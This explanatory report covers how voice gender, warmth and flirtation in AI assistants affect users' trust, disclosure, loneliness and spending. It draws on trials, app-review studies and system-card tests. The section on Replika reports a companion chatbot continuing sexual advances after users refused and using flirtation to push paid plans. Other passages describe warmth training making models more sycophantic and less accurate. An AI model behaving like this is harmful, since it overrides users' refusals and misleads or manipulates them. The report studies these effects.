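The potential gain depends on how many different tasks the voice has. A collections company makes the same request on every call, so it can look for the voice that suits it. If the Chinese debt study is right, switching from a male to a female voice would bring about six more promises per hundred calls. If Jia and colleagues' randomized experiments are a better guide, the switch alone would bring little or nothing, and the company should work on tone and wording first. Plain affirmative statements also worked better than questions in those experiments, and a script is easy to change.

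The developer of a general assistant such as ChatGPT has less to gain from the gender of its default voice, because the same voice discusses everything from car repairs to divorce, and an advantage on one subject can cancel a disadvantage on another. Similarly, the Brigham Young experiment found no overall effect but a penalty on particular positions. Changing the voice's gender with the subject might avoid the penalty, but users would probably find that strange.

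A company could also match the voice to the customer, for example by using a female voice for men. The museum experiment and the debt calls suggest that this might bring in some extra money from them. Neither suggests a comparable way to influence women. The company would also have to guess each caller's gender from a name or a voice.

There is even less reason to expect that a voice's gender will make people follow an assistant's advice for months, because these experiments, like the trust studies, mostly gave people a few minutes with an unfamiliar voice.

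Companies that make many calls can test voices themselves instead of relying on published research. To reliably detect a difference between 48 and 54 percent of people promising to pay, a company would need roughly 1,100 calls with male voices and 1,100 with female voices, using several of each so that one good recording doesn't decide the result. A large call center could finish the test in a day. The company would learn which voice gets the most promises, including promises from people who can't afford to keep them.

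## Do warm voices make people rely on an assistant or confide in it?

In the sales and debt calls, a voice's tone seemed to matter at least as much as its gender. Developers of general assistants also think about tone, especially warmth, the impression that a speaker is friendly and means well. OpenAI's casting team looked for warm voices in 2023, Amazon offers a "Sweet" style for Alexa+, and Google has tested a control for warmth. The worry is that people may believe a warm assistant when it is wrong, or come to depend on it for company.

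An assistant can be warm in its wording or in how its voice sounds. "I'm so sorry, that sounds exhausting" is warm even in a flat voice, and a speaker can make "The pharmacy closes at six" sound kind by saying it slowly and softly. Many experiments vary only the wording, because that requires only a text chatbot, and their results may not apply to the sound of a voice. The main long experiment with voices changed both wording and sound at once.

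### Four weeks with a lively voice or a formal one

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran that experiment at the MIT Media Lab with OpenAI, whose staff were among the co-authors, and reported it in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*. They asked people in the United States to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, and paid $100 to those who finished. They randomly assigned each person to type to the ordinary ChatGPT, talk to a neutral voice or talk to an engaging one. They also randomly assigned people to discuss whatever they liked, a daily personal topic (such as what they were most grateful for) or a daily impersonal one (such as how historical events shaped modern technology). Half of the voice users heard Ember, which sounds male, and half heard Sol, which sounds female.

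The neutral and engaging versions used the same model, GPT-4o, and the same two voices, and differed only in their instructions. The engaging prompt began "You are delightful, spirited, and captivating" and included instructions to express its feelings openly and reflect the user's emotions. The neutral prompt began "You are formal, composed, and efficient" and included instructions to keep a neutral tone whatever the user was feeling.

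These prompts changed what the assistant said as well as how it sounded. Software that rates emotion in speech scored the engaging voice as happier, and software that rates text scored its words as more positive. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that the trial therefore can't separate the effect of a warm sound from that of warm words.

| | Text | Neutral voice | Engaging voice |
|---|---|---|---|
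| Average use per day, in minutes | 4.35 | 5.56 | 6.16 |
| ChatGPT's messages rated empathetic | 47% | 29% | 43% |
| ChatGPT's messages rated as validating the user's feelings | 15% | 9% | 11% |

People spent longer with the voices than with text. They spent 36 seconds a day more with the engaging voice than with the neutral one, or about 17 minutes over the four weeks. Part of the gap between text and voice may come from how the researchers measured time. They estimated it from the messages, using rules of thumb for text, and the text average is below the five minutes everyone was supposed to spend.

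A language model rated the empathy in each conversation by reading the transcript. It rated the ordinary text version of ChatGPT as more empathetic than a voice explicitly instructed to be empathetic. But a transcript doesn't record a softened tone, so the 43 percent may understate how warm the engaging voice seemed to listeners.

The engaging voice also ignored the user's boundaries in 14 percent of its messages, compared with 3 percent for text, according to the same kind of rating. For example, it missed that someone was uncomfortable or needed space. Fang and colleagues suggest that the software may have cut people off before they could finish a thought. If so, the cause was the turn-taking of 2024 voice models, not the lively persona, and a full-duplex model such as GPT-Live might do better with the same prompt.

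### Do people confide more in a warm voice?

To measure self-disclosure, the researchers had GPT-4o score users' messages from 1 to 3 for how much personal information, thought and feeling they contained. A message that mentions the user's age and job at a bakery scores 2 for information, while one that describes years of insomnia and failed medication scores 3.

People disclosed more by text than by voice. Among those who used a voice, people disclosed more overall to the engaging voice than to the neutral one. They shared more personal information and thoughts with it, but not more feelings. People who talked to the neutral voice also used emotional words at least as often as the others.

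The engaging voice's lively manner got people to talk about themselves but not to say more about how they felt. The subjects of conversation may explain this, since people made more small talk with the engaging voice and asked the neutral one for more advice. Someone chatting about the weekend can reveal a lot of facts without saying much about their feelings, but it is hard to ask whether to leave a marriage without mentioning feelings, even to a neutral voice.

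One possible reason people tell a text chatbot more than a talking one is that typing is more private, since nobody nearby can overhear it. The researchers couldn't test this because they did not record where people were when they used ChatGPT. Some participants may also have felt self-conscious speaking to it, as about 70 percent had never used its voice mode before the trial.

People's expectations of machines may also affect whether they confide in a voice assistant. *Text vs. Voice* (Iglesias and Packard, 2023) reports online experiments in which people preferred to disclose information to human agents by voice but to AI agents by text. Iglesias and Packard argue that people see text as the authentic way for a machine to communicate. That view may weaken as talking to software becomes more common, and the experiments took place before ChatGPT had a voice.

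The gap in the MIT trial may also be smaller than it looks, because the scoring favors text. People tend to put several things into one typed message but say them one at a time aloud, so a typed message has more chances to contain something personal. GPT-4o also judged only the words, so a woman who said "I'm fine" in a breaking voice would score a 1 for feelings, even though her voice revealed a good deal about them.

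### Why the trial's conclusions changed

In the first version of their paper, from March 2025, Fang and colleagues reported that among people with the same amount of daily use, those who talked to either voice ended the month slightly less lonely and less emotionally dependent on ChatGPT than those who used text. They also scored lower on problematic use, meaning compulsive use that interferes with the rest of life. The largest of these differences was 0.11 points on a five-point scale, for emotional dependence with the engaging voice. The differences in loneliness were 0.03 and 0.04 points on a four-point scale.

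The advantages faded with heavier use. People who spent a lot of time with the neutral voice socialized less than heavy text users did and scored higher on problematic use. News outlets picked up the finding. The Decoder's *Advanced voice feature draws heavy ChatGPT users into emotional bonds, study finds*, for instance, reported that brief interactions seemed to make people feel better, while longer daily use often did the opposite.

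Fang and colleagues have since replaced these results, and they no longer conclude that a voice protects people from loneliness or that a formal voice harms heavy users. In the abstract of the revised version, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, they write that "no significant effects were detected from experimental conditions". People who chose to use ChatGPT more had worse outcomes, whichever version of the chatbot they had.

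The new abstract doesn't explain the change, but the original analysis had a weakness that could account for it. It compared people with the same amount of daily use, even though the voices themselves affected how long people talked. Six minutes a day was about average for the engaging voice but well above average for text, so a comparison at six minutes matches ordinary voice users with unusually keen text users. The researchers adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, but not for later events, such as a breakup in the second week that sent someone to the chatbot every evening. If such events were making keen users lonelier, voice would look beneficial even if it had no effect.

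The original margins of error also look too narrow. Each version of ChatGPT had about 327 users. Loneliness had a standard deviation of 0.77 points at the start, and people's final scores were strongly correlated with their initial ones. Given these figures, chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 0.03 points between two such groups, so it could easily produce one of 0.04. Yet the original analysis gave that difference a p-value of 0.005. Treating each person's four weekly surveys as coming from four different people would produce roughly this mistake, though Fang and colleagues describe a different method.

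Both versions support the conclusion that the engaging voice did no more harm on average than the neutral one. The researchers made the same point when the first version came out, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI study finds links between ChatGPT use and loneliness*.

The trial was large, but it was unlikely to detect people becoming attached to a voice. To measure emotional dependence, participants rated their agreement with statements such as "I think I am emotionally dependent on the chatbot", and most disagreed with nearly all of them. The first measurement came after one week, when the average was 1.45 out of 5, so the analysis treated any attachment formed in the first few days as part of the starting point.

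Many people also dropped out, and the researchers excluded anyone who missed three days in a row or used the wrong version. They enrolled 2,539 people and ended up with 981. If the formal voice bored some people into quitting, those who stayed with it may have been unusually fond of chatbots. That would raise that group's dependence scores and hide any harmful effect of the engaging voice.

An average can also hide an effect on a small group. If the engaging voice made 2% of people 2 points more dependent and had no effect on anyone else, the average would rise by 0.04 points, which a trial of this size could not distinguish from chance. An effect on 2% of users would still be serious for a product with many millions of them.

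### When the voice is of the opposite gender

The March version also reported that people whose assigned voice was of the opposite gender ended the month 0.17 points lonelier and 0.16 points more emotionally dependent on ChatGPT. Both differences are larger than any the researchers reported between voice and text.

The design weakens some other explanations for this result. The men who heard Sol had not chosen a female voice, so their loneliness can't explain why they had one. A general difference in the voices' appeal is also an unlikely cause. If Sol were more pleasant than Ember, it would affect men and women alike, and the effect would largely cancel out because Sol was the opposite-gender voice for men and the same-gender voice for women. But a quirk that appealed only to men would not cancel out, and with one voice of each gender, nobody can separate such a quirk from the effect of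 gender.

There are stronger reasons to doubt the result. Fang and colleagues called the analysis exploratory. They tested many characteristics, including age, attachment style and past use of companion chatbots, against four outcomes, so some combinations will look significant by chance. The difference is also suspiciously large. Participants' loneliness fell by only about 0.02 points on average over the month, so the gender of a voice heard for six minutes a day would have to matter about eight times as much as everything else that happened to the average participant. Changes in opposite directions can cancel in an average, but such a large effect still seems unlikely. The revised abstract doesn't mention the gender of the voice, and the result is best treated as unconfirmed.

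If this finding held up, it would count against giving people a voice of the opposite gender to win them over. The "female" robot at the Boston museum was better at getting donations from men, but a voice that raises donations could still be bad for someone who talks to it every night. Attraction is an obvious possible cause, but it doesn't explain very well why people would also become lonelier.

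### The few people who use voice a great deal

The finding that remained after the revision is that people who spent more time with ChatGPT were lonelier, saw less of other people and scored higher on dependence and problematic use. People who trusted the chatbot more, or thought of it as a friend, also scored higher on both measures.

Participants had to use ChatGPT for about five minutes a day, but any use beyond that was their choice. Loneliness may therefore have caused the extra use, as when someone turns to a chatbot because their friends have moved away. The researchers also asked about trust at the end of the month, when people who had come to depend on the chatbot would naturally say they trusted it.

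OpenAI and MIT published a companion study of ordinary use, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025). The researchers followed about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode for three months and surveyed more than 4,000 users about their habits. Gulf News reports that they also used software to look for emotional content in about 3 million conversations.

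Emotional conversations with ChatGPT were uncommon. OpenAI said they made up much of the usage for "only a small group of the heavy Advanced Voice Mode users", according to Engadget's *Joint studies from OpenAI and MIT found links between loneliness and ChatGPT*. The Decoder reports that this group formed stronger emotional connections with ChatGPT and more often called it a friend.

People who want company probably prefer a voice to a text box in the first place, and people who enjoy the company become heavy users, so the voice may not have created the bond. The study shows where emotional use is concentrated, which is useful for deciding whom to watch over, but not what would have happened to the same people if ChatGPT had only had text.

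*How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* reports a year-long study of more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries. When loneliness was measured with a single question about emotional isolation, people who increased their social use of chatbots later became lonelier. On a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected later used chatbots more, but chatbot use did not significantly predict how connected they felt later. It is therefore plausible both that chatbot use increases loneliness and that loneliness increases chatbot use. The study looked at using chatbots for company in general and did not examine voices.

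The MIT trial also had no comparison group without a chatbot, so the season or the holidays could have caused the slight fall in loneliness across its groups. The University of British Columbia's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes an experiment that did include such a comparison. For two weeks, 296 first-semester students either texted a randomly chosen fellow student, chatted with a supportive AI "friend" or wrote one sentence a day in a journal. Only the students who texted another person became less lonely, and the chatbot did no better than the journal.

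The UBC chatbot was warm in its wording but had no voice, and a warm voice might have added some benefit. Still, the result weakens the argument that companies should make assistants warm because lonely people benefit. The students were new to university and had few friends nearby, which is about as favorable a test as one could design, but the supportive chatbot did not measurably help them.

The companion study matters to developers because even a small share of users can be many people. If one in a thousand of the 150 million people who use ChatGPT's voice and dictation features each week relied heavily on the voice for comfort, that would be 150,000 people. OpenAI now tests its voice models for emotional reliance before release.

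### Warm words and wrong answers

Two text-based experiments from 2026 tested whether warmth makes people rely more on an assistant's answers, which is different from depending on its company.

In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) randomly assigned each of 199 people a warm or a neutral chatbot and gave them six multiple-choice questions. The chatbot displayed its answer next to each question, and half of the answers were wrong. One wrong answer named Venezuela, instead of Colombia, as the South American country with the most plant biodiversity after Brazil. Participants could look elsewhere, and a browser extension recorded which pages they visited.

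When the chatbot was wrong, people agreed with it more if it was warm. The researchers think a friendly manner made people more likely to accept the chatbot's answer when they were unsure, and they call this effect indirect. Warmth doesn't seem to have stopped people from checking answers. Some participants checked everything and others checked nothing, depending mainly on attitudes they already had, such as how much they trusted chatbots. The participants had little at stake, since they earned ten pence per question.

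People who checked with a second AI system got more answers right, but people who checked with an ordinary web search did not. A company therefore can't assume that a link to a search engine will offset any effect of a warm manner.

The same three researchers got a different result with another task. In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), 407 people in Britain read about a fictional city planning automatic flood barriers. Experts had recommended setting aside money for the project's risks, which would leave less for other public services. Participants decided whether to approve the budget and said how confident they were in the experts. They then talked to an assistant that argued against the experts, and decided again.

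Every version of the assistant used the same arguments. The warm version opened by praising the user's question and added emojis. Some versions also tailored their explanations to the user's job, studies or hobbies.

The plain, neutral assistant was the most persuasive. People's confidence in the experts fell by about 7 points less, on a 100-point scale, when the assistant was only warm or only tailored. An assistant that was both did about as well as the plain one. The researchers suggest that a reference to someone's hobby fits a chatty assistant but sounds odd from a formal one. Praise may also have made people suspect that the assistant wanted something. The separate effects of warmth and tailoring were no longer significant when the researchers accounted for the length and readability of the answers, so those differences may partly explain the results.

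None of this made a detectable difference to what people decided. Of those who had first approved the budget, 54 to 60 percent rejected it after talking to the assistant, depending on the version. Only about 145 of these people had a warm assistant and a similar number had a neutral one, so even a gap of ten percentage points would not have been statistically significant. More importantly, over half of those with the neutral assistant abandoned the experts' advice and sided with the chatbot.

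Warmth may matter most when people have nothing else to go on, as is often the case when someone asks an assistant for a quick fact. The quiz had right answers that most people didn't know, so a friendly tone may be enough to settle a guess between Colombia and Venezuela. In the budget experiment, people could weigh the assistant's case for themselves, and there was no right answer. The warm and neutral assistants in that experiment also didn't differ much, since people rated even the neutral ones 4.49 out of 7 for warmth. Modern chatbots are friendly by default, and making one cold takes deliberate effort.

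These results apply only partly to speech. The researchers suspect that emojis made the warm assistant seem less competent, and a voice assistant can't use emojis. It can still say "Great question", and listeners can't skim past such praise as readers can.

*The AI's Poker Face*, the debate study mentioned earlier, supports the same conclusion as the flood budget. In it, 616 people argued aloud with an AI. The AI's flattering accommodation affected how they experienced the conversation but was not associated with changes in their opinions, so people may enjoy flattery without being persuaded by it.

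Warm wording can also help users. In *Mind the Style* (Derner, Kučera and colleagues, 2026), people navigated a map with help from a chatbot that was either friendly and supportive or direct and task-focused. The friendly version raised satisfaction and improved task completion. A developer that removed all warmth as a precaution would lose these benefits, and the flood experiment suggests that the assistant might not even become less persuasive.

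The closest evidence on warmth of sound by itself still comes from commercial phone calls meant to get people to agree to a payment, such as Salient's test with the slightly apologetic voice. These calls don't measure whether listeners are more likely to accept a wrong answer in a kind voice than in a flat one. That would be easy to test by changing only the voice in a cascade.

### Does making a model warm make it less accurate?

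In the quiz and the flood experiment, the researchers fixed the assistant's answers or arguments in advance, so warmth could change only how people received them. In a real product, warmth may also change the answers. *Personalized to Persuade* cites a finding by Ibrahim and colleagues that training language models to give even superficially warm replies can make them less accurate and more inclined to tell users what they want to hear.

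One possible reason is that people often show kindness by not contradicting each other. If a man writes that he is exhausted and that he has stopped his antibiotics because he feels better, correcting him makes the reply less comforting. A model that learns from many comforting replies could learn to avoid correcting people as well as to avoid sounding cold. OpenAI's personality team describes a related problem, in which a model gushes over mediocre ideas.

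The two effects would multiply. In an invented example, if a neutral assistant gets 10 answers in 100 wrong and users accept half of those mistakes, they end up with 5 false beliefs. If training for warmth raises the errors to 13 in 100, and the friendlier manner leads users to accept 60 percent of them, they end up with nearly 8, an increase of more than half. Neither the rise in errors nor the rise in acceptance looks alarming by itself, so a company that tests accuracy and users' reactions separately could underestimate the combined effect.

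A developer that wants a warm voice may be able to avoid the problem by using a cascade, where softening the voice doesn't change the facts in the answer. Training a full-duplex model to sound kinder could also teach it to agree more. GPT-Live's background text model may protect the answers to harder questions, but not what the voice says to be nice while the user waits.

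## What is known about flirtatious voices?

Flirtation adds a suggestion of romantic or sexual interest to warmth. A nurse, for example, can sound warm to every patient without seeming to flirt. A designer can put flirtation cues into an assistant's words, such as teasing or compliments on the user's appearance, or into its sound, such as breathiness and sighs. An assistant may therefore still sound flirtatious after a company removes suggestive lines from its script.

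### Breathy, honeyed and slow

In 2025 ElevenLabs listed "seductive" and "sultry" among the top three categories of emotional voice on its website. The company has since made these categories less prominent, but it still offers voices labeled "flirty" and "temptress". *Sexualised synthetic personas encode and amplify gendered power asymmetries through voice* reports a test in which 120 people in the United States and Canada listened to such voices.

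The researchers chose three female and three male voices that ElevenLabs advertised as flirtatious, with names like "The Parisian temptress" and "The velvet rogue". Each voice read a suggestive script from ElevenLabs' website and excerpts from the Rainbow Passage, a neutral text that speech researchers often use. After each recording, listeners picked the three most suitable adjectives from a list of 36. Five of the 36 counted as sexualized: exotic, flirty, intimate, seductive and sensual. The table shows the share of chosen adjectives that were sexualized.

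| Text | Female voices | Male voices |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestive script | 57% | 46% |
| Neutral passage | 36% | 18% |

Someone choosing adjectives at random would pick a sexualized one 14 percent of the time. By that standard, the male voices seemed barely flirtatious when they read neutral text, but the female voices still seemed flirtatious. With the neutral text, the most common adjectives for two of the three men changed from ones like "seductive" and "creepy" to "confident", "serious" and "intense". For two of the three women, the most common adjectives were "seductive", "sensual" and "intimate" with either text.

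The prompts used to create the voices may explain this. All three female prompts asked for a breathy voice and two for a "honeyed" one, while the male prompts described the voices as "smooth" or "like aged whiskey". A voice designed to be breathy sounds that way whatever it reads, including a text about rainbows. ElevenLabs seems to have relied more on sound to make the female voices flirtatious, and more on the words they spoke for the male voices.

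The flirtatious voices were also slower, at 2.4 syllables per second compared with 3.8 for ordinary informative voices. The flirtatious men had an average pitch of 70 Hz, about 41 Hz lower than the informative men, but the women's pitch hardly differed. The researchers did not vary speed, pitch and breathiness separately, so the experiment can't show which of them made a voice sound flirtatious.

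Accent may also have affected the scores. The prompts described three of the six flirtatious voices as French or "Mediterranean", so a listener who chose "exotic" because of an accent would have raised the sexualized total. With only three voices of each gender, one or two unusual recordings could explain much of the gap between women and men.

The 25 men attracted only to women were more likely than the other listeners to choose sexualized adjectives for the female voices reading the suggestive script, and less likely to choose negative ones. Other people found these voices forced or uncomfortable. A man attracted to men wrote that one recording sounded like "a teenage boy's idea of what sounds sexy". A company that tested a flirtatious voice mainly on straight men could badly overestimate how much everyone else would like it.

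The experiment measured how the voices came across in short recordings, not how they affected behavior. Someone who calls a voice seductive might confide in it, buy something from it or hang up. ElevenLabs also markets these voices for video games and films, where the flirting is usually between characters, whereas an assistant with the same voice speaks to the user.

### Advances that continued after a refusal

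Evidence about assistants that flirt with their users comes mainly from companion chatbots, which companies design to act as friends or partners. One of the best known, Luka's Replika, had more than 10 million registered users in October 2024. Users can choose whether their Replika is a friend, a mentor, a sibling or a romantic partner.

In *AI-induced Sexual Harassment*, Namvarpour, Pauwels and Razi (2025) examined complaints about Replika on the US Google Play Store. They began with 154,315 English reviews written between September 2017 and October 2023. After removing very short and long ones, they used software to select 35,105 with a negative tone. A language model flagged 1,040 of these as possible complaints of sexual harassment, and human readers confirmed 800. The table sorts the complaints by what happened, and some reviews fall into more than one category.

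| Complaint | Reviews |
|---|---|
| Sexual behavior that continued despite objections | 177 |
| Unwanted photos, or requests for photos | 106 |
| Flirting followed by an offer of a paid subscription | 93 |
| Settings or commands that failed to stop the behavior | 85 |
| Sexual behavior very early in the relationship | 79 |
| Uncomfortable role-play | 23 |
| Too little detail to classify | 317 |

More than a third of the reviews detailed enough to classify described advances that continued after the user objected. Some users had said "no" or "stop", and others had repeatedly downvoted the messages. One reviewer chose the "brother" setting to prevent flirting, but Replika flirted anyway. Twenty-one reviewers said they were minors.

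In the cases involving payment, the chatbot typically started a romantic conversation or sent a blurred photo, and the app then offered a premium plan to let the user continue. At the seventh message, one user received a prompt to view blurred lingerie pictures because the chatbot "missed" the user. A language model might flirt because it learned to from other users, but someone at a company has to build a feature that blurs a picture and charges to reveal it. Luka also ran advertisements in 2024 promoting flirting, role-play and provocative selfies.

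The timing of the complaints also suggests that product decisions contributed to them. Complaints rose around September 2022, when Replika's avatars began sending selfies, and peaked at 2.97 percent of the month's reviews that December, when Luka extended erotic selfies to male avatars. In early 2023, Italy's data protection authority barred Replika from using Italian users' data, citing risks to minors and emotionally vulnerable people. Luka then restricted sexual features, and the complaints fell sharply.

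These counts don't measure how many Replika users had such experiences. People often write reviews because something went wrong, and Namvarpour and colleagues looked for complaints. But they discarded the longest reviews to save money, which probably removed some of the most detailed accounts, and the language model may have missed others. The reviews rarely include the conversation, and the study has no separate figures for people who spoke to Replika aloud.

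For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people who had begun romantic relationships with AI systems as young adults, 13 of whom also shared parts of their chats. One woman told her companion to stop making sexual remarks, and it apologized and then started again. Another said that her AI boyfriend used to block her during arguments, and that winning him back used up her free daily messages, so she had to pay for more.

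Six of the 16 had their relationships with general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude, DeepSeek and Grok. A man who used ChatGPT said it sometimes started flirting before they had established a romance, though the fictional scenes he had set up with it may have encouraged this. His experience suggests that developers who never intended to sell a companion also need to decide what their assistants do when a conversation becomes intimate.

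### Where companies draw the line

Laws on companion chatbots set some limits, but companies still have wide discretion over romance, and they have used it very differently.

When OpenAI demonstrated GPT-4o in May 2024, many people heard its voice as flirtatious, and the demonstration set off the dispute over Sky. The wording of its remarks about an employee's hoodie and about blushing was harmless, but its laughter and teasing tone made them easier to hear as flirting. Nobody in the demonstrations had asked for a romance. OpenAI's idea that ChatGPT should be a cheerleader in romantic matters rather than a participant could guide its answers to a user who wanted a girlfriend, but it didn't specify how much the voice should laugh while helping someone prepare for a job interview.

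Apple has ruled out romance most firmly. Its software chief, Craig Federighi, said in June 2026 that many chatbots try to draw people in and encourage them to reveal things about themselves to build a connection. He said Siri is there to help and is "100 percent not into" being a romantic partner, according to MacRumors' *Apple's Craig Federighi* (2026). Apple can take this position more easily than a company that sells companionship, because it makes most of its money from devices and services that people buy for other reasons.

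Early testers found that the new Siri can end a conversation. *Apple’s upgraded Siri is built for business, won't be your AI girlfriend* (Bonggolto, 2026) describes a user who tried to get Siri to discuss an explicit image. Siri replied, "I am ending this conversation," and the user could no longer respond in that thread. This is very different from the earlier Siri's reply that it would blush, but one tester's experience with an image doesn't show how the new Siri answers someone who says he loves it. Federighi also talked about what Siri says rather than how it sounds, and the ElevenLabs experiment suggests that a voice can seem flirtatious even when its words are neutral.

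Elon Musk's xAI, by contrast, introduced more sexually explicit companions (Fortune, 2025). One of Chen and Hiniker's participants, a 19-year-old man, had a companion on xAI's Grok. He told it he was feeling down, and its reply made him feel better. The companion then asked for more detail and offered to "sweet-talk" him for a while. One exchange can't show how these companions usually behave, but it shows how flirting can prolong a conversation that might have ended naturally.

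OpenAI has changed its plans for sexual content several times. In early 2025 it relaxed the Model Spec so that "only sexual content involving minors is considered prohibited", according to Wilkins's *OpenAI Says It Will Move to Allow Smut*. That October, Sam Altman announced that ChatGPT would allow erotica for verified adults from December. heise online's *Adult Mode* noted at the time that it was unclear whether he meant a little flirting or sexting. The company delayed the launch twice and shelved the project in March 2026, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026).

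According to the Financial Times, as summarized in the AFP report *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot* (2026), some employees had questioned whether an erotic chatbot fitted OpenAI's mission of benefiting humanity, and investors thought the commercial gain might not justify the damage to the company's reputation. Thurrott's *OpenAI is No Longer Working on ‘Adult Mode’ for ChatGPT* quotes the newspaper on further worries that the chatbot could encourage unhealthy attachments and expose minors to sexual content. OpenAI said it wanted long-term research on sexually explicit conversations and emotional attachment before making any decision.

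In September 2026, ChatGPT still restricted erotic content and had no launch date for its proposed adult-content option, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026). OpenAI instructs its models to take extra care with romantic or sexualized role-play when users are under 18.

The shelved version would have been text only. Parameter reports that OpenAI planned to keep its restrictions on explicit audio, images and video, so even its most permissive plan did not include erotic speech. Those restrictions don't settle how much a voice may tease or flirt without being explicit, which is the question the GPT-4o demonstration raised.

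### The case for letting adults choose

People who want to allow romantic personas generally argue from personal freedom. Altman said OpenAI should "treat adult users like adults", and OpenAI gave users' freedom as the reason for the looser rule in its 2025 Model Spec. On this view, an adult who wants a flirtatious companion and knows it is software is making a private choice, and a company needs a better reason than its own distaste to refuse. Fortune found clear evidence of large demand for chatbots that can be romantic or sexual.

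Some users describe benefits. One of Chen and Hiniker's participants, a 20-year-old trans man with autism, thought his companion was well worth $40 because it could relate to his family problems and helped his mental health. Another man chose an app because it allowed explicit images that its competitors did not. The researchers who tested the ElevenLabs voices criticize them as stereotyped but acknowledge that technology can empower women sexually and let queer and trans people experiment with sexuality and gender.

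Bans can also harm users. Namvarpour and colleagues mention research in which users became distressed when a company changed their companion's behavior. They also quote a Replika user who needed to talk about a somewhat sexual problem but couldn't, because the app reserved such topics for paying customers. A crude filter on an ordinary assistant could also prevent that user from discussing the problem.

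This case applies to people who want a romance, and many of the Replika reviewers had asked for a friend, so most of the complaints don't contradict it. A company could satisfy both groups by keeping flirtation off until an adult turns it on and stopping it as soon as they ask. But it would first need to know which users are adults. OpenAI estimates users' ages from their behavior, and such estimates will sometimes be wrong. If a system wrongly classified 5 percent of a million teenagers as adults, 50,000 teenagers would be able to turn flirtation on.

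Agreeing to a romance with a chatbot also doesn't mean agreeing to everything it might do. One Replika user paid for the romantic partner setting and still complained that the chatbot was sexually aggressive. The argument from freedom is weakest for selling. A man who turns on a flirtatious persona hasn't agreed to let the company use his affection to sell him a more expensive plan. A company could offer the romance without the sales pitches.

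### Testing whether flirtation changes behavior

Both sides would benefit from knowing whether flirtation makes people trust an assistant more, tell it more, spend more on it or do what it recommends. Newser's *OpenAI Drops Plan to Release Erotic Chatbot* (2026) reports that OpenAI wanted more research, partly because hard data on the effects of intimate chats were lacking. Reviews and interviews can't provide that data because nobody assigned the flirtation at random.

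In telephone experiments by Jia and colleagues, the closest thing to a randomized test, a coquettish tone persuaded fewer customers than a gentle or a stern one. This is some evidence against the idea that flirting gets people to comply, but people might respond quite differently to a voice they had chosen themselves. Chen and Hiniker also cite a randomized trial in which AI companions drew some groups' time and energy away from their relationships with other people, though the trial studied companion use in general rather than flirtation.

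A better test would compare flirtation with warmth instead of coldness, because a flirtatious assistant is usually friendly as well. Everyone in the trial could talk to a warm assistant, with participants randomly divided into four equal groups. One group would hear a few flirtatious lines, one a breathier, slower voice, one both, and one neither. This would separate the effect of the words from that of the sound. The researchers would need several male and several female voices.

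A study of flirtatious voices would need to script the assistant's advice in advance, because a romantic role can change what a language model says. In *AI Will Always Love You*, Grogan, Kay and Pérez-Ortiz (2025) told several of Meta's Llama models to act as the user's girlfriend, husband or other partner, then had them match names such as "Eric" and "Dianne" with words such as "powerful" and "timid". The romantic roles made the models' associations more biased on some tests and less biased on others, and the models refused more often than they did without a role.

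Participants could rate their trust in the assistant. To measure reliance, researchers could ask them quiz questions on which the assistant was sometimes wrong. To measure compliance, they could have the assistant recommend something harmless, such as a short walk. To measure spending, they could give each participant $10 to keep or spend on extra conversation time. A trial with 800 people could reliably detect a difference of 0.2 standard deviations in trust or disclosure between those who heard the flirtatious voice and those who didn't. Detecting a difference in spending would take many more people, about 2,200 in each group to distinguish 5 percent of users buying extra time from 7 percent.

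Consent is the hardest part of the design. If researchers announce that they are studying flirtation, participants will watch for it and may behave differently. If they keep it secret, they will subject some participants to the unwanted advances that Replika's reviewers complained about. A reasonable compromise is to recruit adults who agree beforehand that they might get any of several personas, including a flirtatious one, and to let them switch it off at any time. The results would then apply only to people who are willing to be flirted with, and would not show how flirtation affects people who only want help with a practical task.

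Researchers couldn't ethically try to make lonely people fall in love with a chatbot to see whether it harms them. They could study long-term effects in adults who already have romantic AI companions, although even making the companions less flirtatious might upset some users. A companion company could more safely start by turning off subscription offers during romantic conversations for a random half of its users. Comparing the two halves would show how much of its revenue depends on those offers.

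## What checks does a voice pass before and after release?

OpenAI tests its voice models for sexual content and emotional reliance before releasing them. The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) describes the company's early worries about emotional reliance. A system card is a developer's report on the safety tests it ran on a model before release.

While testing GPT-4o, the model whose teasing voice reminded people of *Her*, OpenAI noticed that some people spoke as if they had formed a bond with it. One example was "This is our last day together." Such remarks seemed harmless to the company, but it wanted to study what happened over longer periods. It suspected that speech would make people more likely to attribute human qualities to the model. A lifelike voice might lead people to trust wrong answers. People who socialized with the model might also need other people less, which could help those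 who were lonely but harm healthy relationships.

OpenAI also worried that users, who can interrupt GPT-4o whenever they like, might carry that habit into conversations with people. UNESCO had made a similar argument about obedient female voices, though OpenAI did not mention gender here.

OpenAI did not measure emotional reliance in 2024, but measured persuasion. More than 3,800 people in US states without a close Senate race either heard a political audio clip or had a conversation, and the speaker was either GPT-4o or a human. GPT-4o's clips shifted opinions 78 percent as much as human clips, and its conversations shifted them 65 percent as much as human conversations. A week later, both of GPT-4o's effects were close to zero. OpenAI rated the voice a low risk for persuasion. The experiment compared GPT-4o with people, so it doesn't help a company choose between two synthetic voices.

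Most of the other tests didn't measure how GPT-4o sounded. OpenAI turned written test questions into speech, played them to the model and scored only the words of its replies, except where it had to judge the audio directly, as in tests of voice cloning. To test whether the model treated all speakers equally, OpenAI varied the user's voice, using 27 human voice samples and three of its own voices, and kept the assistant's voice the same. A test of the assistant's gendered presentation would vary the assistant's voice and keep the user's the same.

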